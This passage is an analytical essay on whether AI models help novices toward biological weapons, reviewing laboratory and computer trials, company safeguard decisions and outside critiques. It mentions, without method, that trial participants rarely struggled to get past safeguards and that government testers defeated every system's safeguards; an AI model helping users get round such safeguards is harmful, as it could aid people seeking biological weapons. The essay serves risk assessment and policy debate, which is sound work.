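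SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak also argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor. But fewer than one in five of that group succeeded at either of the other core tasks, which suggests that inexperience still stops most people from doing harder work.

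### Novices at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit in a trial conducted entirely on computers. Researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI used eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and LAB-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others, in alternation. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, usually one each, for up to 13 hours.

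Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, so the ratio of the accuracies is smaller, at roughly 3.5.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models, above the virologists' average of about 22 per cent. Novices with models also outscored experts on a set of questions about human pathogens, by 41.3 to 31.0 per cent, but scored below them on a molecular biology set, by 25.3 to 32.5 per cent.

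These comparisons with experts come from the ten people who answered the written questions, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, it is striking that people with no scientific background could beat virologists on questions about virology laboratories, with ordinary access to models and no instruction in biology.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53 per cent with models and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed. They think this removed the need to search the literature, which a model could have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

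Zhang and colleagues also reported that about 90 per cent of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. This finding is weak evidence about the protections companies added in 2025, because Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, came out halfway through the trial and only 11 per cent of participants used it. Participants who mentioned no difficulty may also not have asked for anything that a safeguard should block.

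### Why people did worse than the models they used

Models working alone outscored novices who had access to them on most of the sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. In molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent.

Hong and colleagues suggest that such a gap could arise because novices, unlike the experts who write the test questions, may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer.

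Comparing the two trials partly separates these problems. In the computer trial, participants could give the model a question that was already well written, so knowing what to ask was a smaller obstacle. Their answers were still much less accurate than the model's, which suggests that they had trouble judging what it told them. More than 80 per cent tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

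In the laboratory, participants also had to work out what to ask. Deferring to the models was riskier there too, because anyone who followed their advice on the DNA task would often have requested the wrong materials. A novice can therefore go wrong by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice, and may not know enough biology to tell which is which. In the milk example, the student might ignore correct advice about detergent and then spend a week replacing a dye that wasn't causing the problem.

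Hong and colleagues found no clear link between novices' success at keeping cells alive and how much text they exchanged with the models or how many images they uploaded. This fits less well with the explanation that novices simply needed more practice at asking questions, because those who used the models most should then have done better. However, the estimate for text was very uncertain, and a long conversation can consist of poor questions.

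Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could show a problem that a novice could not describe. METR reported this figure as one reason the trial might understate what models can do. Righetti added that many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that other companies may need months to build useful tools around it. A determined attacker might do better than the average participant at both.

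Giving trained scientists the same laboratory tasks and models would be a better test of the explanation. If they gained much more than novices, the novices' difficulty in asking questions and judging answers would probably explain much of the difference. Righetti recommends piloting trials with experts now, but warns that such trials are harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

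### What the trials imply for the decisions of 2025

The laboratory trial bears most directly on Anthropic's decision, because Claude Opus 4 was one of the models. Anthropic had said that an uplift of 2.8 or less in a real-world trial would keep the risk acceptable. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is 2.62, just under that limit. This result would have been a substantial argument for leaving Opus 4 under ASL-2 if Anthropic had had it in May 2025.

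The trial's result would probably not have settled the matter. Anthropic's policy required a model to be far enough below the threshold, and 2.62 leaves little margin. Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text in the trial, so the result is an average over three companies' products. Anthropic's threshold also concerns weapons, while the trial covered skills needed for only part of the process of making one.

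The result also supports Anthropic's assumption, made with little evidence, that models would help more with written plans than with laboratory work. The company applied its limit of 2.8 to written plans because of this assumption. Opus 4's uplift on written plans was 2.53, while the laboratory trial produced estimates of 0.79 for the main outcome and 1.32 from the later analysis of the same tasks. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different tasks.

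The trial is less direct evidence about OpenAI's models, because Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among those tested. They list o3, which had similar troubleshooting scores, and GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks. To reach OpenAI's High threshold, a model must enable a novice to create a known threat. About 95 per cent of the people with models failed to complete three harmless tasks that resemble part of that work. This result is better evidence than multiple-choice scores of whether a model can enable a novice, and it makes it less likely that OpenAI's models had reached High that summer.

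The computer trial supports the view that models had made specialist knowledge much easier to get. It adds little to what the companies knew in 2025, because its results match those of Anthropic's planning trial and the companies' doubts were about whether better answers would lead to success in the laboratory. Together, the trials show large gains on written problems and small or uncertain gains in physical work.

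These results do not make the decisions unreasonable at the time. Before learning the results, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues thought models would more than double a novice's chance of success, and a company that had asked for outside advice would probably have heard something similar. Afterwards, the forecasters changed their views of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate, which covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

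### Later trials and the developers' response

Anthropic kept running trials after May 2025 but shifted its focus to experts and to a higher threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state programmes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a full protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial, and, as in the earlier planning trial, nobody carried out the protocols.

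| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift over internet only | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The rise in scores from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 overstates the progress between the two models, because participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. The uplift figures partly correct for this by comparing each group with a control group that had the same time. Opus 4.5 was only slightly more helpful than Opus 4 when measured by uplift.

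Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of more than 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important warning sign. Opus 4.5 came within 2 per cent of the uplift limit, and Anthropic still judged it to be below CBRN-4. In May, an uplift about 10 per cent below the earlier limit had been too close for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. To explain the difference, Anthropic said that the new limits were highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and that written protocols may be a poor guide to what people can carry out. But it admitted that the case for placing Opus 4.5 below CBRN-4 was less clear than it would like.

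In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. Biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 on average with help from models and 0.37 without it, and none of their plans was fully workable. As with novices, the evidence of uplift among experts comes from written work. No developer has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

The laboratory trial's result did not lead any of the three companies whose models it included to withdraw their safeguards. Google DeepMind kept its protections on Gemini 3 Pro after considering the early findings, and Anthropic kept applying ASL-3 after Hong and colleagues published. OpenAI considered earlier laboratory studies for GPT-6 Astra but still treated the model as High.

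There are good reasons not to remove safeguards because of one trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published, the companies had released stronger models than the ones tested, and newer models were less prone to some of the kinds of mistakes that had held novices back. But keeping the safeguards indefinitely is harder to justify if the companies don't say what evidence would be enough to remove them. A larger trial that ruled out even a modest benefit from current models would be a reasonable standard, but none of the companies has committed to such a test.

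Righetti, whose trial found no significant uplift, also argues in the METR post that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Good filters take months to develop, and early use helps a company find the filters' faults and block fewer harmless questions. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster written tests are still a good guide, and tightening the protections on existing models if a trial shows more uplift than expected. Tightening would not help with models that people have already downloaded, because the company can no longer change the safeguards on those copies.

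## How outside observers judged the decisions

Most outside commentary on these decisions appeared before the results of the large laboratory trial were available, so commentators had to rely on the companies' own tests, usually with less detail than the companies had about them. They rarely disputed the scores but disagreed about how often a novice with good advice would still fail and what a company should do while that was unknown.

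### Justified as a precaution

Three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in applying ASL-3.

They could hold both views because, as with any rule-out test, they trusted low scores more than high ones. By June 2025 the leading models had passed most of the public tests. Their scores no longer reassured anyone but did not prove danger either. Ho and Berg agreed with Anthropic that nobody could exclude the risk.

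Physical trials would provide better evidence, but they are hard to run regularly, and Ho and Berg thought that expecting them might be too demanding. They suggested a trial every six months or so. They warned that a ready-made laboratory could make models look more useful than they would be to someone starting from nothing, and that a short trial could make them look less useful. Both warnings apply to Active Site's trial.

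"Cannot rule out" is an easy verdict to reach, however, because tests too weak to exclude danger would justify safeguards for every capable model. Ho and Berg did not name a result that would have changed their minds, but they noted that Claude 3 Opus, released about 15 months before Opus 4, had stayed below Anthropic's most conservative thresholds. The same general approach had therefore cleared an earlier, much weaker model.

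Nikki Teran praised OpenAI more warmly in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran is a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The article commends OpenAI for classifying the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk", publishing a detailed system card, using outside testers and continuing to monitor the product after launch.

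Teran judged OpenAI's conduct more than its evidence, and did not discuss the agent's test scores or ask whether it differed from o3. OpenAI had assumed, based on expert advice, that an attacker would need the model for weeks or months, but the article presents this as a discovery.

Teran left open whether the safeguards would work, asking how well they would resist bypass attempts, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, partly answers these questions for the industry as a whole. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as the other's. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested.

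### Practical skill still protects the public

Scholars of past weapons programmes tend to doubt that better information makes much difference. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, makes this case in detail in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would put biological weapons within reach of the untrained.

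The main historical evidence comes from the Soviet Union. An institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there took five years to produce it. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took another three years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

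Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes from such cases that written instructions leave out part of what their writers know, and that even complete instructions need adjusting for each new place. The milk example shows the second problem on a small scale. The one-page instructions presumably worked in the original laboratory, where people washed the glassware differently.

The article also disputes the claim that AI troubleshooting removes the barrier. A user without enough knowledge of the field cannot tell whether the advice is right, and even correct advice does not give anyone the skill to carry it out. An expert can judge the advice better, but still has to test it at the bench.

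Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as unwritten tips that better tools could put into words. Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not know that a particular habit makes an experiment work. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some is part of an organisation's working practices. Turning a finished agent into a weapon also takes several stages, each with its own skills and ways to fail.

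The laboratory trial supports part of this argument, because novices did act on wrong advice about assembling DNA. The point about teams is harder to apply to the decisions of 2025. Stepnogorsk was an industrial site working for a state, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern individuals or small groups, who might attempt something much smaller. The Stepnogorsk staff also had nobody to question until the visitors arrived. Documents were not enough for them, but we can't tell from this case how much of the visitors' help a patient adviser could have given remotely.

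Ben Ouagrham-Gormley names no developer or decision, and advises governments, not companies adopting voluntary safeguards, to strengthen export controls and inspections and not turn to regulation first. But the article's criticism of analysts who begin with worst-case scenarios does apply to Anthropic, whose rule required it to assume that a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

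Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, takes a similar position more briefly in *AI and bio-threat assessments*. Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but says this possibility "remains distant". Most of the essay is about using AI to detect weapons programmes. Vogel argues that AI systems are poor at assessing tacit knowledge in someone else's programme, which is a different question from whether they can teach it. Vogel does not discuss the companies' decisions either.

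*Tacit Knowledge*, by Abi Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, comes closer to what the companies tested. It describes biology as an apprenticeship in which students learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. A student may need more than 50 attempts to handle small volumes of liquid properly. A novice who handles a sample too roughly will ruin it without knowing why, so they have nothing useful to tell a chatbot. The article also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about a billion dollars and trained specialists, whose attempted biological attack harmed no one.

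Olvera concludes that most tests measure textbook knowledge and so may measure the wrong thing. SecureBio's virology test is one of the few exceptions, though Olvera is unsure whether it captures enough practical skill to predict what people can do. Olvera expects a lack of practical skill to become less of a barrier as laboratories automate, but not yet for a novice working alone.

A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration. In the reader's experience, most of the work takes only basic coordination, and first-year chemistry courses teach many of the checks that Olvera presents as a matter of feel. The reader also thought the cult was unusually incompetent and therefore a poor guide to what others could do. The trial partly supports both Olvera and the reader, since most novices handled liquids and kept cells alive, but few completed the harder tasks.

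The precaution could be justified even if all these writers are correct. They argue that novices nearly always fail, but Anthropic and OpenAI had to ask whether a model raises a small chance of success by enough to matter. The history of programmes that had no AI help cannot settle that question, though it is a reason to start from a low estimate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had done so in December 2024, when it judged that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. Those models were weaker than Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

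### The barrier is lower than people think, and the safeguards came late

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject the sceptics' starting point in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for RAND that xAI cited when it released Grok 4. They argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge "may create a false sense of security". They released a first version on 12 June 2025, one day before Ho and Berg published their more cautious review.

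Their argument begins with people who did difficult technical work without the usual training, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and made an explosive. They use these cases and earlier efforts to write down laboratory procedures to list what such a project needs to succeed. They argue that a language model can put each item into words.

Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a live virus, which they chose as a test case for other viruses. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that these models could already guide a motivated user to develop a biological weapon.

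If these observers are right, the 2025 safeguards came at least half a year late. Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet under its baseline protections, and Meta had released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download.

The evidence does not support that conclusion. Brent and McKelvey showed that models can describe the work, but nobody followed the descriptions in a laboratory. Specialists also know what to ask and when an answer is incomplete. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person succeeded, but not how many others tried and failed. It also comes from chemistry, where, as Olvera points out, trace contamination usually does not matter. In biology, a stray organism multiplies and can take over the whole culture.

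In the trial, a few people without AI completed all three core tasks, so long hands-on experience is not strictly necessary for this part of the work. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. But people with newer models than the ones they discussed did no better on that measure than people without AI, so the trial gives little support to their view that the models of 2024 had already removed the barrier.

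Others used test scores to reach the same conclusion about timing. SecureBio had found that a model from February 2024 already outscored the median virologist. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes this as part of a wider pattern, noting that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 per cent on a test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 60 per cent for experts. Ho and Berg were less impressed by that test because many of its questions reminded them of a science quiz.

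In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected an AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

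The experts' answers, if taken literally, implied that the risk had risen fivefold before OpenAI treated any model as High. The institute's later survey about the laboratory trial, which Parry and colleagues reported, is a reason not to read them that way. It began after o3's result was public, yet its median forecast for a similar disaster in the same year was again 0.3 per cent. The participants were a different panel and may not have known about o3. They may also have found the test result less alarming as a fact than it had seemed as a distant possibility.

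The July survey supports acting on plausible risk. The median expert estimated a 1.25 per cent chance of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies also made their safeguards hard to defeat and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost 90 per cent of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), but AI companies control only the first.

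### Too little published to judge

Ho and Berg supported Anthropic's decision but objected that outsiders could check little of it, because Anthropic had not published the rubric for its planning trial or explained where its limits came from. Ho and Berg too noticed that the fivefold limit looked impossible to reach, though Anthropic had not specified whether scores could exceed 100 per cent.

They also suggested that Anthropic's unexplained "raw uplift" limit of 0.8 refers to the gain divided by the assisted score. A fivefold uplift then gives (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8, so the two limits are equivalent. That equivalence makes this a better explanation than a gain of 80 percentage points or an average score of 80 per cent. By this formula, Opus 4 had a raw uplift of about 0.6, from scores of 63 per cent with assistance and 25 per cent without.

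Companies have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because a detailed rubric could show an attacker which steps matter. Ho and Berg accepted that, but saw no danger in publishing the range of possible scores or how hard the testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best. They also acknowledged that Anthropic had published more than anyone else. None of the evaluations they reviewed from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had its own clear threshold, so outsiders could criticize Anthropic's limits partly because Anthropic had stated some.

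Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized the companies more broadly in June 2025. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that companies report strong results and then declare a model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI had placed o3 below High although it matched or beat experts on several biology tests. Google DeepMind had cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing it with people. As far as Stein-Perlman could tell, Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 4 mainly because it was weaker than Opus 4, which does not make it safe.

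All three examples are models that a company cleared to go without the tighter safeguards. Thin reporting weakens that kind of decision more than a decision to add safeguards, because going without them requires evidence that the risk is low, while adding them requires only a plausible risk. The criticism therefore applies mostly to leaving o3 and Sonnet 4 without the tighter safeguards, and much less to protecting the stronger models, ChatGPT agent and Opus 4.

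Stein-Perlman also suspected that companies underestimate their models by testing them poorly. On one set of AI research tasks, a Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Google DeepMind's score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company allowed the model several attempts. These examples apply only partly to biology, because a programmer can run several answers and keep the one that works, while a novice in a laboratory may have no quick way to tell which answer is right. But missing tools, or a model that gives up early, would lower a biology score just as much.

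These complaints arise because companies evaluate their own models. Ho and Berg noted that a company has an incentive to test weakly or report little, because a worrying result brings extra costs. A company's warning about its own model is therefore more believable than its reassurance, although a warning can also advertise how capable the model is. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the newsletter Transformer's statement that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

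In a follow-up post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman observed that by the end of that summer Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all come to accept that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their case for safety therefore had to rest on blocking misuse and preventing theft of the model. This answers part of the June complaint, since a company that accepts this possibility no longer has to explain away high scores. Outsiders now need good evidence about filters and security, but companies have their own reasons to keep that evidence secret.

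### Did Anthropic weaken its promises?

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of dropping an early promise. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next set of rules would be ready before a model needed them. Lovely found no such definition in the May 2025 policy.

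Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels mean. It later added, correctly, that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic had added its CBRN-4 threshold in March. But Lovely answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", meaning tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold, and that the new policy had no detailed ones.

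Lovely also complained that this change was missing from the main list of policy changes, though it appeared in a marked-up copy linked from the same page. Anthropic objected to the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time, because its board must approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution and had not found that Opus 4 required it. That defence would make the promise meaningless, because Anthropic has still not confirmed that any model crosses the lower threshold, and by that reasoning the duty to define the next level would never have arisen.

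Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so the charge that it broke a rule is weak, but the charge that it weakened a commitment is stronger. The weakened commitment also matters to the Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, and outsiders could have checked that claim more easily against tests fixed in advance. Another reader mentioned that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the release, and Lovely replied that this was the more significant retreat. That change affected protections that Opus 4 was about to need, while the missing tests concerned a later model.

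### What public bodies concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review by a large international group of scientists, describes the decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind without approving or criticising them. It finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises biological risk and calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed.

The most widely endorsed review of the subject has weaker evidence for substantial help than its wording suggests. It cites the Opus 4 system card for a "real-world uplift study" in which models gave substantial assistance, but the participants in Anthropic's trial only wrote plans. It also lists the largest experiment on the subject, a trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, as not yet reported. Hong and colleagues published the results of that trial the same month the review came out.

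According to the review, good evidence is scarce because a realistic study of weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes, and because governments classify much of the relevant data. The review therefore leaves open whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. It also describes a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that even help to a state such as Russia is a reason for deep concern. Thresholds based on help to novices do not address that danger.

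The UK AI Security Institute was more confident. It found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. It also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95 per cent interval).

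Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the second figure as making success "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect because the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent of the other group, or 2.7 times as many people. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by AI work, but this did not test whether non-experts could carry out their own.

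Transformer also quoted the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* went further, describing laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". The first statement is compatible with the American trial, where some novices succeeded with models and about as many succeeded without them. The second implies that people without models would have failed, a claim that needs a comparison group to support it. The institute said it hoped to release more of its laboratory results later. Its report combines results from many models and avoids comparing developers, so it does not assess any company's decision.

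### Who changed their minds after the trial

Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters before and after the laboratory trial. Most had expected models to help much more than they did, yet fewer than half lowered their estimate of the danger. The 15 who had predicted the results most accurately reacted similarly. Six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak, eight kept it and one raised it, and the group's median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

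The forecasters' answers also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the forecasters learning the trial's result and seeing one another's forecasts. Some of the change in their answers may therefore reflect agreement with other forecasters more than the trial itself.

Their answers about future trials help to explain the small change. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 5 per cent without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and the estimate includes accidents unrelated to chatbots. People who think laboratory skill has only this much influence on the total would not change their estimates much after one disappointing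 result.

### A checklist for the next decision

These disagreements suggest six questions to ask the next time a company tightens its safeguards or decides not to. The table applies them to what Anthropic and OpenAI had published when they released the two models.

| Question | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company state in advance what result would count? | Partly. It set limits for most tests, but nobody could have reached one of them | No. It published human scores for comparison, but no score that would mean High |
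| Was the model clearly different from the last one the company cleared? | Yes, in the planning trial and the expert sessions | Only in finding obscure information. Troubleshooting scores hardly moved |
| Did novices try the work in a laboratory? | No. They wrote plans, using a model without safeguards | No. They took quizzes, using a model with safeguards |
| Could outsiders check the evidence? | In part. Scores and limits were public, but the rubric was not | In part. SecureBio reported its own tests, but one question set was private |
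| Do the safeguards match the feared misuse? | Mostly. They suit an attacker who needs weeks of help better than one who needs a single session | Mostly. They also cover trained users, whom the High threshold leaves out |
| Did the company say what would reverse the decision? | It allowed for a return to ASL-2 after more testing, but gave no figure | No |

Anthropic's decision is easier to defend than OpenAI's as a judgement about a particular model, because Opus 4 had changed in ways the company had decided beforehand to measure. Teran and Barak defended OpenAI's decision as a choice about acceptable risk, which is a stronger defence than claiming that ChatGPT agent had reached a level that o3 had not. Someone who shares Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of practical skill could reasonably reject both decisions, but would need to say how small the remaining chance of success is.
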